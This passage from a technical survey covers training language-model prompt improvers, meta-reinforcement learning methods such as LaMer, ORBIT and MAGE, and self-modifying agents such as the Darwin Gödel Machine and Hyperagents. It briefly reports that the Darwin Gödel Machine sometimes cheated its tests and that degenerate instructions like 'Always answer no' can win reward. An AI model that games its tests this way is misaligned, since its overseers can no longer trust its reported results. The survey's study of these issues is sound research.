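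The gains over the starting prompt are harder to interpret because they compare the best of ten scores with an average. The best of ten scores for the unchanged starting prompt would be about 1.5 standard deviations above its average, or roughly 46% on Dark, 39% on Read and 33% on PutOn. With batches of five, the trained improver beats these figures by only one or two points, while the untrained improver falls short of all three. On these task types, training may mostly have taught the improver not to make a usable prompt worse. On Cool and Place, the same estimate is only 20%, so the edits clearly helped, though the untrained improver achieved most of the gain too.

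Two runs give some direct evidence that the trained improver uses the record. In a Read run, it identified that the only successful attempt had picked up and read an item, and added this to the prompt. In a Cool and Place run, it told the solver to look for a fridge. No training task required reading or cooling. However, heating and cooling an object take almost the same steps, so a memorised prompt for heating would also help with cooling. It would be useful to know how well the best prompts from the training types work, unedited, on the test types.

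### Rounds beyond the training data

The starting points for training came from the first four rounds of the loop, but the tests ran for ten. Shalev and colleagues found that the average best score kept rising after round four. This is limited evidence of continued progress, because the best score so far can never fall. If all ten prompts in a run were equally good, about 60% of the best prompts would come after round four by chance. The actual shares were 55% and 45% in ALFWorld, for batches of three and five, and 32.5% and 37.5% in MiniHack. The best sign of continued progress is that a quarter of the best ALFWorld prompts with batches of three came from round ten, compared with about a tenth expected by chance.

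### Transfer to a different benchmark

The researchers also tested the MiniHack improvers on all six ALFWorld task types. With batches of five, the trained improver beat the untrained one on four types, most clearly on heating, where it scored 40.6% against 21.9%. With batches of three, it did worse on all six, including cleaning, where it scored 39.6% against 56.7%. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to the sparser rewards that small batches give during training.

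Averaged over the six types, the trained improver scored 54.0% with batches of five and 43.9% with batches of three. The untrained improver scored 48.2% with batches of five and 52.3% with batches of three. Since a developer can choose the batch size, the most useful comparison is probably between their best scores, 54.0% with training and 52.3% without it, which is a small gain.

Singhal and colleagues also found that much of the benefit did not carry over to new tasks. They trained a separate improver on each of three benchmarks. On its own benchmark, each improver wrote prompts that scored 8 to 24 points higher than the untrained model's. On JustLogic, a set of logic problems that none of them had trained on, the advantage was 3 to 4 points. Larger gains on JustLogic were possible, since prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.6% and the best trained improver's scored 54.4%.

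### The cost of one training step

With batches of five, one training step of In-context Training uses

16 starting points × 8 new prompts × 5 episodes = 640 solver episodes

A single-task environment with the same batch would need 16 × 8 = 128 answers. The meta-environment needs five times as many episodes, 640, plus 128 prompts that the improver has to write. An ALFWorld episode can take up to 25 actions, so 640 episodes can require up to 16,000 calls to the solver, though ordinary training on ALFWorld would have equally long episodes. Training each improver took about 20 hours on a machine with four Nvidia GH200 chips.

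The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of problems used to score each prompt. Singhal and colleagues used 32 starting points per step, with eight prompts for each starting point and ten problems for each prompt, so each step needed 2,560 solver answers. Their 50 training steps needed 128,000 answers, though each was a single reply rather than a long game.

### What a suitable family of tasks needs

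The problems in a family have to share something that instructions can express. In Mittal and colleagues' number-guessing game, the solver looks for a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. If the target is always 137 or 793, a solver that knows this needs at most two. With ten possible targets between 1 and 100, knowing them only cuts the maximum from seven guesses to four. Chen and colleagues' method gained less on loosely related exam questions than on databases, and they describe finding suitable families as an open problem.

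Training tasks should also be ones where a better strategy can change the result. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which their solver became much more accurate when it reasoned for longer, because they expected prompts to work mainly by guiding reasoning. They also removed training questions on which prompting made no difference. One training run in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) used task families where a standard harness could be improved on and where giving the same answer every time scored poorly. The check on constant answers is worth copying because, if the right answer is "no" 80% of the time, "Always answer no" may be the instruction that earns the most reward, and the improver learns nothing useful from discovering it.

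The solver also needs some early successes. GRPO provides no learning signal from a starting point if all eight new prompts fail on every task in the batch. If each episode has an independent 2% chance of success, this happens 62% of the time with batches of three tasks and 45% of the time with batches of five. With a 10% chance of success, it happens 8% and about 1% of the time. Successes also give the improver something to copy, as in the Read example.

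Each training step produces hundreds or thousands of episodes to score, so the verifier has to be automatic. ALFWorld and MiniHack work well because the games themselves detect when the solver has finished the task.

Training on several varied families of tasks works better than training on one. Mittal and colleagues found that a model trained on four games together earned 19% more reward on average than models trained on each game alone. When they left one game out of training and tested on it, the model still beat the untrained one by an average of 14%. They also found that models trained with only a success or failure signal after each game coped better with changes in feedback than models that had seen the correct answers. A model that will have to improve its reasoning without seeing correct answers should therefore probably be trained without them.

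### Building environments with MetaGym

Shalev and colleagues released MetaGym, a Python library that turns an existing environment into a meta-environment. It works with environments that follow Gym, a common interface in which a program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. In MetaGym, the action is a whole system prompt. The library runs the solver with that prompt on a batch of tasks in parallel, then returns the records of all attempts and the success rate. ALFWorld and MiniHack are built in, and the library includes instructions for adding other environments.

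MetaGym leaves some decisions to the developer. It returns a success rate rather than a change in that rate, so a reward for improvement also requires the old prompt's score, preferably on the same tasks. In the published example, a setting selects the training problems but does not by itself keep whole task types separate. For ALFWorld, the developer still has to decide, for instance, whether heating and cooling are different enough for one to test what an improver learned from the other.

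## Training over several rounds

Learning to Self-Evolve rewards each edit according to the score immediately after it. This undervalues edits that reveal information useful for later edits. Suppose the algebra solver writes only final answers, so the record shows which ones are wrong but not why. The improver can guess at a useful rule, or it can tell the solver to write out every step. The longer answers often exceed the length limit, which lowers the score, but the next record shows that the solver's mistake is dividing by x.

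| First edit | Starting score | After round 1 | After round 2 | Total for both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a rule | 50 | 60 | 62 | 122 |
| Ask for every step | 50 | 45 | 85 | 130 |

One-round training gives the guess a reward of +10 and the request for steps a reward of −5, so the improver learns to guess. Over two rounds, asking for the steps gives both a higher total score and a higher final score than guessing.

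### Learning across a sequence of episodes

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model over a sequence of episodes, and can reward it for actions in an early episode that improve its results in later ones. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. The robot spends one episode finding the ingredients and then has to cook, and only the cooking counts towards its score.

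Training repeats this in many kitchens. Within one kitchen, the robot can adapt using what it has seen so far. Between kitchens, an outside algorithm updates the robot's weights so that it gets better at adapting. For a language model, what it has seen so far is the text in its context, such as earlier attempts and notes about them.

### LaMer

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced LaMer, which applies this idea to language models. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting position, and stops once it succeeds. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The earlier attempts and reflections stay in the context. The same model acts and reflects, so it is both solver and improver, and each reflection is an edit.

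LaMer gives an action credit for rewards in its own episode and in later ones. For an action at step t of episode n, the return is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward from step t to the end of episode n, and g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the reward for the whole of the next episode. The cross-episode discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later episodes count. (A separate discount applies to the steps within an episode, which the examples below ignore.)

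A success earns 10 and a failure earns 0. If the model fails twice and then succeeds, its actions receive these returns:

| Discount γ | Episode 1 (failed) | Episode 2 (failed) | Episode 3 (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 (LaMer's default) | 3.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

A failed attempt gets no credit for the information it revealed when γ = 0, but nearly as much credit as the successful attempt when γ = 0.9.

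The discount γ also determines which of the two algebra edits training would favour. At γ = 0, the guess has a value of 60 and the request for steps has a value of 45, so training would favour the guess. At γ = 0.9, the values are 60 + 0.9 × 62 = 115.8 and 45 + 0.9 × 85 = 121.5, so it would favour the request. At LaMer's default of 0.6, it would favour the guess, by 97.2 to 96.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the best discount factor depended on the environment. It was 0.6 for two of their environments and 0.9 for Minesweeper, where early moves reveal information about hidden mines.

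### What LaMer achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Minesweeper, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and Webshop (a simulated online shop). They compared LaMer with prompting methods and four ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. The strongest of the four was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation. In each update, GiGPO used 24 independent attempts per task and LaMer used eight sequences of up to three attempts, to keep the amount of experience equal.

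The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one or three attempts. Reflexion is a prompting method in which an untrained model reflects on its failures.

| Method | Sokoban, 1 | Sokoban, 3 | Minesweeper, 1 | Minesweeper, 3 | Webshop, 1 | Webshop, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, shown its earlier attempts and reflections | – | 47.9 | – | 60.4 | – | 74.0 |
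| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer beat the version of GiGPO that could see its earlier attempts, which is the fairest comparison, by 8 points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 15 on Webshop. But LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop, so ordinary training is better for those tasks when the model gets only one attempt. LaMer's training also took about twice as long, because the model must finish each attempt before starting the next.

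The reflections contributed much to the model's performance. On Minesweeper, it solved 80.5% of boards when its context held only reflections, 69.5% when it held only the earlier attempts, and 74.4% with both. The reasoning in the reflections can still be poor. In one published example, the model recommended a cell because it was not next to any revealed cell, then wrote that the same cell was next to a revealed 2.

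LaMer also helped with types of household task the model had not trained on. On the ALFWorld split that Shalev and colleagues later used, LaMer scored 81.0% on cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% on moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

### Keeping the rules but changing the start

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues published ORBIT, a method that uses no reflection prompts and keeps the full transcript of earlier episodes in the context. The rules, rewards and hidden facts, such as the map of a maze, stay fixed across a sequence of three episodes. The environment draws a new starting state for each episode, whereas LaMer always returns to the same one.

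Lin and colleagues define success in terms of regret, the reward that the model loses because it has to learn as it goes. Over T episodes with rewards G⁽¹⁾ to G⁽ᵀ⁾, the regret is

T × J* − E[G⁽¹⁾ + … + G⁽ᵀ⁾]

where J* is the average reward per episode of the best possible policy for that particular task. If the best policy for a maze succeeds 90% of the time, it averages 2.7 successes in three episodes. A model that succeeds 30%, 50% and 60% of the time averages 1.4, so its regret is 1.3. The first term doesn't depend on the model, so minimising regret means maximising the number of successes. That number is ORBIT's training reward, with no discount for later episodes.

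The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-8B in the third episode of two games it had not trained on.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Maze, ordinary training accounts for most of the gain. On Mastermind, it made the model slightly worse, and only training on sequences helped.

The researchers also counted how many new states each model visited in the second episode after failing the first. The untrained model averaged 1.6, the model with ordinary training 4.1 and the ORBIT model 4.7. Since ordinary training produced most of the extra exploration, ORBIT's advantage probably comes more from using what the model finds than from exploring more.

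### MAGE: rewarding the final episode

LaMer and ORBIT both reward early successes, which discourages a model from sacrificing an attempt to gain information. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) instead rewards each episode by how much its score improves on the previous one. With a starting score of zero, these changes add up to the final episode's score. The model can therefore lose early games while it studies its opponent and still earn the full reward.

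This is exact only without a discount, and MAGE uses a discount factor of 0.6. An action in the first episode is credited with that episode's score, R₁. The second episode's reward subtracts R₁, but discounting reduces the subtraction to 0.6 R₁. The first score therefore keeps 40% of its weight, compared with 100% in LaMer.

MAGE's training includes tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. In tic-tac-toe, the opponents include a search program, a random player and players with fixed habits. The model plays three games in a row against the same opponent, without being told which one it is, and the opponent may change for the next sequence.

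Changing opponents complicates the scoring, because a random player is easier to beat than the search program. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each sequence only with others played against the same kind of opponent. When they mixed opponents within a comparison group, the success rate at tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

The table shows their success rates in percent at the end of a sequence.

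| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 41.4 | 65.6 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

MAGE's lead over LaMer on Webshop should be read with caution. LaMer scores 70.3% in this comparison, but 89.1% with only three attempts in its own paper. The two set-ups differ, for example in whether the model reasons at length before acting, and LaMer may have worked badly in the one used here. MAGE's other leads over LaMer range from 1.6 to 8.5 points, and in poker MAGE only ties with ordinary reinforcement learning.

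### Adapting to one task is not yet a strategy

A LaMer reflection that recommends opening a particular cell is useless on the next Minesweeper board. As with RISE and ExIt, what carries over to new tasks is a general skill in the weights, not a written strategy. The methods differ in how far the notes themselves could be reused:

| Training | What stays the same within a sequence | Where a note from the sequence could help |
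|---|---|---|
| LaMer | The whole task, including its starting position | Another attempt at the same task |
| ORBIT | The rules and hidden facts | The same maze from another starting point |
| MAGE, in its two-player games | The opponent's way of playing | Any game against that opponent |
| LatentGym | A hidden rule shared by ten different tasks | Any task that follows the rule |

Mittal and colleagues' LatentGym training comes closest to teaching a model to find a strategy. Across six kinds of game, models trained this way earned on average 39% more reward than models trained on single games, when tested on the hidden rules used in training. In number guessing, their reward rose by 75% from the first game of a sequence to the last, while it fell by 11% after single-game training.

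Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the model had become better at gathering evidence or at using it. One model played the first few number-guessing games, then another took over with the full transcript. When the sequence-trained model replaced the model trained on single games in the early games, the reward in the later games rose by 1% to 17%. When it replaced that model in the later games, their reward rose by 13% to 30%. Training therefore mainly improved the use of evidence in this game, though the balance varied in the other games.

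A model can notice a pattern without acting on it. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model without this training, wrote that the nine earlier targets all lay between 1461 and 2278. It then opened the tenth game by guessing 5365, the middle of the full range.

### Giving credit to an edit that pays off later

Training over more rounds makes it harder to tell which edit improved the solver's score. If the score jumps in round five, the cause could be the latest edit, a rule added in round one, or the removal of a bad rule in round three.

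The simplest way to assign credit is to give every round the same amount, as ORBIT does. As a result, an improver that makes one good edit and four harmless ones learns to repeat all five. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, also spreads credit equally over episodes and leaves open how to judge what a single episode contributed.

A discount gives less credit to earlier rounds, but an edit's value may have little to do with how soon it helps. Merging twenty overlapping rules into five could be the most useful edit in the sequence even if its benefit takes four rounds to appear. With a discount of 0.6 per round, it would receive only 13% of the credit for that benefit.

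*MemQ* (2026) records which stored memories helped to create later ones and passes credit back along those links. If the round-five edit built directly on the merged rules, the two would be one step apart in this record, although they are four rounds apart. With the same factor of 0.6 per step, the merge would receive 60% of the credit. The method improved results across eight benchmarks, where it learned which memories to retrieve. Nobody seems to have tried it on edits to a solver's instructions.

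Different early edits also make later edits hard to compare. Suppose GRPO samples eight sequences. By round three, each has different instructions, so a mediocre edit can look good because it followed two excellent ones. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, met this problem when training a model to keep notes on long series of conversations. Their solution combines two kinds of comparison:

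- A local comparison returns to the saved notes from just before one conversation, samples several ways of updating them, and scores each immediately. All the updates start from the same notes, so the comparison is fair, but it misses later effects.
- A global comparison scores the notes at the end of the whole series, using questions about each conversation to credit the updates made during it. This catches an early fact that a later update overwrote, but the sequences no longer share a starting point.

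One-round training on edits uses only local comparisons. When Yan and colleagues added local comparisons to global ones, their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.6 to 49.7.

Gradually increasing the length of the series mattered much more. The researchers trained on up to 8 conversations, then 16, then 32. Without these stages, the score was only 24.1, because early mistakes in the notes spoiled everything that followed. A developer training an improver over many rounds should probably start with two or three.

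### When the value of an edit keeps changing

Even perfect credit assignment measures an edit's value only for the current model. Early in training, the improver may not know how to use a detailed record. If asking for every step lowers the algebra score to 45 and the next edit only raises it back to 50, the scores from the two rounds add up to 95, compared with 122 for guessing. Training then makes the request less common, so the improver gets less practice with the detailed records it needs to learn from.

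Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their method, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. During training, the exploiting policy gets the relevant facts about each problem directly, so it can learn before exploration is good. The exploring policy then learns to find those facts.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, also train separate policies. They found that methods trained to maximise total reward got stuck without exploring when exploration meant giving up early reward. An improver could similarly practise on detailed records before it has to decide when to ask for them. This is untested, but it would need only a fixed instruction for the solver to show its steps.

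### When the solver and improver share weights

LaMer and MAGE use the same weights for acting and reflecting, so training either role changes the other. This effect can be strong. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) trained models to improve at reflection rather than at a particular task, and their first attempts also became significantly better, even though they had no reflection to use at that point.

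That side effect is welcome, but it changes what the improver has to learn. The line "Substitute each answer back in" may add 10 points for a solver that never checks its answers. Once training has taught the solver to check without a reminder, the same line adds nothing and takes up space, so rewards measured with the earlier solver are out of date.

A rising score also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose an edit raises the score from 50 to 60 early in training and from 70 to 75 later. The final score has risen by 15 points, but the gain from an edit has fallen from 10 points to 5. A developer can separate changes in the solver from changes in the improver by pairing the new version of each with the old version of the other, much as Mittal and colleagues swapped models partway through a sequence.

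Whether training one role helps the other depends on the direction of the updates. Let u be the direction in weight space that most improves solving and v the direction that most improves reflection. A small step of size η along v changes the solver's performance by roughly

η (u · v)

Improving reflection also improves solving if the dot product u · v is positive, but makes it worse if u · v is negative. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, train a research agent with shared weights, and their formal argument that reflection training helps the solver assumes that u · v is positive. Their system did better with reflection training than without it. However, a language model judged how useful each reflection would be, so the reward did not depend on whether the next attempt improved.

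Two roles can work better with shared weights than with separate ones. In Memory-R2, one role extracts facts from a conversation and another decides how to update the notes. The system scored 49.7 with shared weights and 44.3 with separate weights. But both roles correspond to the improver. The solver's counterpart, the model that answers the questions, stayed frozen during training to keep the reward stable.

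*STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) also found that two roles did better with one shared set of added weights than with a separate set for each. Sharing worked only when training continued to replay good attempts from earlier rounds. Without the replay, performance dropped sharply, and the model's output format had broken down by the fourth pass of training.

Freezing the solver, as Shalev and colleagues did, avoids the moving target, but the solver can then improve only through better instructions. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also froze the improver's weights and searched for better instructions for the improver. The improver rewrites the solver's prompt after each attempt at a game, and later attempts count more towards the score. On three text adventures that the search had not used, the average score rose from 0.286 with the improver's original instructions to 0.414. The best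 competing method scored 0.325.

A developer who wants to train both the improver and the solver can alternate, training each for a while with the other frozen. After each switch, the developer needs to measure the starting scores again. Otherwise, the improvement reward would be calculated from an old solver's score and a new solver's score, which would count the solver's own progress as an effect of the edit.

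## Letting the model change the procedure by which it improves

Alternating training makes the improver better at editing, but GRPO, the algorithm that updates the improver, stays the same throughout. A developer could add another model to improve how the improver learns, but that model would need its own procedure, and something else would have to improve that. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding levels this way leads to an infinite regress. In practice, every system has an outermost layer that the system itself cannot change.

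A developer still has to decide how far out to put that layer. For the algebra improver's instruction, "Read the failures and add one rule for each", the options are:

- Fix the instruction. *RSI-Opt* (2026) works this way. A language model revises the policy of an agent that designs optimisers, but the model's own instructions and weights never change.
- Learn it from outside. A separate algorithm tries different improvers and keeps whatever leads to better edits. Learning to Self-Evolve does this with the improver's weights.
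- Make it editable. The improver can change its instruction to "Group the failures by cause" and follow the new version in the next round.

An improver usually works within fixed rules, even when its program can be edited. Liu and colleagues note that access to the program does not imply access to the rules for evaluating and accepting changes, so Generalized Agent Iteration treats the two as separate questions.

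### From proof to testing

The classic design for a program that can change how it improves itself is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code and the goal to look for a proof that some rewrite of the code would serve the goal better. The machine makes the rewrite only once it has that proof. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

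According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), each rewrite made under this rule is globally optimal, because the proof must also show that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. But this guarantee depends on the axioms being accurate. To prove that "Substitute each answer back in" will help a language model, the machine would need a formal description of how billions of weights behave on problems users have not yet asked. It is much easier to test the instruction by running the model on some problems.

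Gödel Agent (2024) replaces the proof with such a test. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the agent reads its own code, tries it on a task, has a language model write changes into the running program, and then calls itself again. Passing a test is weaker evidence than a proof because a bad change can pass by luck or by cheating, and the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes cheated.

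The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each round, an agent from the archive modifies a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same agent solves the tasks and edits its own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works only when the tasks require the same skill as self-modification. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code. The system also has a fixed step, in which a handwritten prompt instructs a model to read the record of a failed task and propose what to change next.

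An agent that scores well may still produce poor successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates each agent by the performance of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this rating's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

An improver that edits itself can also get worse. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2024, is a program that improves other programs and then receives its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

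### Hyperagents

Hyperagents, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, removes the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt. It puts the solver and the improver in one Python program, and the improver can edit all of it. At the start, the solver just calls a language model once. The improver can run commands and edit files, and its instruction amounts to "modify any part of the codebase". The language model's weights stay frozen.

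Each round picks parents from an archive, and each parent writes a modified copy of itself. A parent with score α and n working children is chosen with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α_mid is the average of the three best scores. Suppose α_mid is 0.60. A program that scores 0.60 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 0.50 and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to try the weaker program next.

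The main experiment ran for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In paper review, the solver predicts whether a conference accepted an AI paper. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The system practised on rewards for walking forward and was tested on rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows the median test score over five runs.

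| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with its fixed prompt rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

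The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement in judgement. The starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, so only about 0.2 of the rise has to come from better judgement.

The fixed improver did significantly worse than Hyperagents on both tasks, which is good evidence that editing the improver helped. But the fixed improver was weak to begin with, and in most runs it failed to correct the answer format in 100 rounds. Hyperagents also did better than a Darwin Gödel Machine whose prompt people had adapted to the tasks, but that difference was not statistically significant. The main benefit of Hyperagents therefore seems to be that it saved people the work of designing a good improver. The two systems did differ visibly on the robot task,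 where Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted system often found only rewards that made it stand tall.

In coding, the editable improver gave no clear advantage. Over 80 rounds, Hyperagents went from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain of about 18 percentage points. The original Darwin Gödel Machine gained about 16 and finished higher, at 0.307. One would expect this if programming skill already carries over to self-modification.

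### Measuring the improver with imp@k

A high score for the finished solver doesn't show whether the improver got better. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze an improver, give it a starting solver and let it produce up to k new solvers. They pick the best one on a validation set and calculate

imp@k = test score of the chosen solver − test score of the starting solver

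They used it to test whether an improver that had developed on paper review and robot rewards could help with a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level math problems. The table shows the median imp@50 with 95% confidence intervals.

| Taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Solver only | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
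| Both | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit, so it must have learned something that applies beyond its original tasks. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, had an imp@50 of 0.0.

However, the starting graders again scored zero because of their output format. There are four possible grades, so random guessing in the right format would score about 0.25, and an improver that had only learned to check the format would do quite well on this test. Starting from a grader that already works would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues did this with the human-designed ProofAutoGrader, and 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. They did not repeat the run with the original improver, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the learned one.

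The learned improver may mainly provide a head start. When the improvers could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the programs taken from earlier runs reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference.

One version of the improver added code that records every score and compares the average of the last five with the average of the five before. Another added a memory of what each change had done. In one run, the notes record that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, and that a later change overcorrected, so the solver accepted 94% of them. The improver then wrote explicit criteria for rejection. It added both features without being told to, though a programmer could have supplied them at the start.

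The system can change more of its own improvement procedure than the Darwin Gödel Machine can, but not all of it. The evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the number of rounds stayed fixed, and in these experiments so did the rule for choosing parents.

### Learning the improver's instructions from outside

Meta-TTL, from April 2026, keeps more of the system fixed. The improver rewrites only the solver's prompt, and a separate model rewrites the improver's instructions during training:

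1. The improver works with the solver on one training task for several attempts.
2. The separate model extracts facts about the task from the record, then uses them to find faults in how the improver handled it.
3. It writes new instructions for the improver.
4. The old and new instructions both go through a set of validation tasks, and the new ones replace the old if they do better on average.

The comparison divides each task's result by how much scores on that task usually vary, so that one game with easily improved scores can't outweigh the rest. It requires no minimum margin, so new instructions that are no better than the old ones can pass by luck.

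Lou and colleagues found that the resulting instructions were mostly about how to learn. For example, they tell the improver to work out whether a failure came from bad guidance or from the solver not following good guidance, and to record the conditions under which a discovery worked. When the researchers used GEPA for the search instead, the instructions filled up with facts about particular games and helped less on new games.

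The learned instructions also helped outside text adventures. On customer-service tasks in a domain not used in training, the score was 0.433 with the original instructions and 0.583 with the learned ones. Training took 12 to 15 rounds and cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark.

The choice of training tasks also affects how well a learned improvement procedure transfers. *FreeEvolve* (2026) learned written procedures for improving agents and applied them in new environments. Procedures learned in a single environment transferred unevenly and lowered the average score on Terminal-Bench. A procedure learned jointly in two environments improved every reported result.

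### Changing the solver and the improver at different speeds

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) lets a system revise its improver while it is still improving the solver. The solver follows a written skill, and the improver follows five, which cover diagnosing a failure, finding relevant earlier edits, deciding how many edits to try, proposing them and writing them into the files.

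The solver's skill changes every round, in response to its worst failure. One failure is too little evidence for judging the improver, so the improver's skills change only every second round by default. The system writes up the recent edits and their effects as a failed task. The same five-part improver then reads this report and revises its own skills.

Wang and colleagues measure the improver by its "meta-productivity", the average gain from the edits it writes. If U(s) is the score of the solver's skill s, and the improver with skills m writes K new versions s′₁ to s′_K, this is

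P(m | s) = E[(1/K) Σₖ (U(s′ₖ) − U(s))]

This is the improvement reward from Learning to Self-Evolve, averaged over several edits. The search chooses which version to work on next based on this average, the version's current score, and how often that version has already been picked. A solver with a middling score can be the better choice if its improver keeps producing gains.

The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems. OfficeQA asks questions about documents, and SealQA asks questions that need a search engine.

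| Skills | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 29.2 | 92.3 |
| Fixed solver skill | 36.1 | 29.4 | 90.4 |
| Solver skill changes | 48.9 | 37.2 | 92.3 |
| Solver and improver skills change | 55.3 | 45.3 | 94.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to revising the improver. But of the two systems, only the one in the last row could try several edits per round or borrow ideas from other lines of development. On OfficeQA, removing the skill that decides how many edits to try lowered accuracy to 35.6%, so the extra attempts may explain much of the gain. *Dalek* cites evidence that, with equal budgets, automatic changes to a harness don't consistently beat giving the solver more attempts.

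The results also seem to vary a lot between runs. The 55.3% on OfficeQA came from five rounds with two revisions of the improver. A separate experiment with six rounds and three revisions reached only 48.9%, the same as without revisions. On ALFWorld, the gain was one extra success in 52 episodes.

That separate experiment also tested how often to revise the improver. Accuracy on OfficeQA was 48.9% with a revision every two rounds, 41.4% with one every four and 39.8% with one every eight. Each system had three revisions in total, so those with longer gaps did worse despite running for more rounds. Wang and colleagues think the improver's skills go out of date as the solver changes, though with this much variation the result needs to be replicated. In *You Live More Than Once* (2026), a system that revised its improver was ahead of one with a fixed improver for most of the run, which gives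 some independent support for revising it.

### Adding layers instead of editing the improver

Meta^n, from August 2026, keeps the improver's procedure fixed and adds layers to the solver. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), the procedure reads the solver's code and the record of its attempts, then writes a new layer of strategic guidance and helper functions that runs before the existing solver. It repeats this with the enlarged solver until new layers no longer raise the validation score.

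For the algebra solver, the first layer might supply a function that checks answers. Based on how the solver uses this function, the procedure might then write a second layer that selects which problems need the check.

The argument for this design is that a program that edits itself has to leave some of its editing procedure unchanged to stay stable, which in practice limits it to about two levels. A fixed procedure can't damage itself, so it can add as many layers as are useful. But Meta^n is hardly recursive by the test used earlier, because its procedure for writing layers never changes.

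Meta^n beat earlier self-improving agents on eight families of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it was the only method in the comparison to score above zero. Most of the benefit of stacking layers came from the information each layer passed to the next. This suggests that a good record of earlier work can matter as much as the freedom to rewrite the improver.

### What reinforcement learning would add

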